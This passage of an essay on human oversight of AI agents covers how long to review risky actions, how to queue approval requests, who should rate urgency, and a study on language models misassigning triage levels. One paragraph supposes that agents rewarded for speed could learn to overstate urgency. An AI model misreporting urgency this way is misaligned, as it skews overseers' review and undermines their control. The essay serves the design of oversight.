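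Suppose again that the deletion has a 4 per cent chance of being a mistake that would cause a loss of 50,000 units, and that each ten minutes of review halves the remaining chance. The first ten minutes reduce the expected loss by 100 units per minute, the second ten by 50, the third by 25 and the fourth by 12.5. If the overseer's time is worth 15 units a minute and nobody else is waiting, the review should last 30 minutes. If delaying other requests causes a loss of 30 units a minute, the review should stop after 20 minutes.

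If the deletion can stay on hold, the overseer can answer the other requests first and then give the deletion its full 30-minute review. A shorter review makes sense only if the deletion has a deadline or the queue never clears. If the queue never clears, the organisation needs more overseers or fewer requests.

Leaving the most dangerous reviews until last is risky because the overseer may be tired by then. Under Turan's assumptions, a bad action is most likely to get through at that point. Since these requests can wait, the overseer could instead set aside time for them, perhaps the next morning. The requests would also need a maximum waiting time, so that newer ones did not keep being reviewed before the deletion.

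### Who decides how urgent a request is

All of these rules need someone or something to estimate the harm and the time available. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some current products request approval for every action, some follow rules the user has written, and some let the agent ask when its own confidence is low. These triggers determine whether a person sees the request, but not how soon the person must answer.

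The agent is an obvious candidate to rate urgency because it has the most information about the task. But it can easily be wrong, for example if it doesn't know that a database is the only copy. Training could also lead it to overstate urgency if developers reward agents for finishing tasks quickly and requests marked "urgent" get faster answers. This risk is inferred from incentives, not from experiments. The designers of the Manchester system similarly worried about patients exaggerating their pain.

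Facts that software can check offer some protection. Software can read a certificate's expiry date and verify whether a backup exists or data is leaving the network. Besanson's purchasing rule depends only on facts of this kind, namely which tool the agent is using and the amount of the order. Besanson advises against having a second language model judge whether an action is acceptable. These checks resemble the Canadian modifiers, in which a measured temperature or a known fall height sets the level. Software checks work for the kinds of request that the designer has foreseen, and other requests still need judgement.

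Language models have so far done poorly at the closest medical equivalent. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on assigning Emergency Severity Index levels. When the models saw a patient's complete record, they agreed moderately to substantially with the correct level, with a weighted kappa of up to 0.70. When they followed a conversation between a nurse and a patient and could choose when to commit to a level, the best model reached 0.295. Three experienced clinicians who read the same 50 conversations scored between 0.887 and 0.943, and they tended to wait longer before deciding.

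The models based their decisions mainly on the patient's first statement of the problem. Removing that statement changed their accuracy at every later stage, while removing later parts of the conversation made almost no difference. The models could pick out warning signs from the rest of the conversation when asked, but did not use them to set the level. Their answers clustered at levels 2 and 3, and matched one another more often than they matched the correct level, so majority voting did not solve the problem.

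Language models wrote most of the conversations, and the systems tested included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which are no longer the newest, so later models may do better. But an agent's request can have the same structure as these conversations. It might open with "broken link on a help page" and mention only near the end that the link exposes customer records, and a model that ranked it by the opening would rank it far too low. Moving the important facts to the top might not be enough. When Srirag and colleagues moved the patient's complaint to the end, the models' accuracy returned to its usual level once the complaint appeared, so the models were apparently responding to its content more than its position. It would be safer for the agent to state in separate fields what will happen without an answer and when, and for a fixed rule to set the level from those fields.
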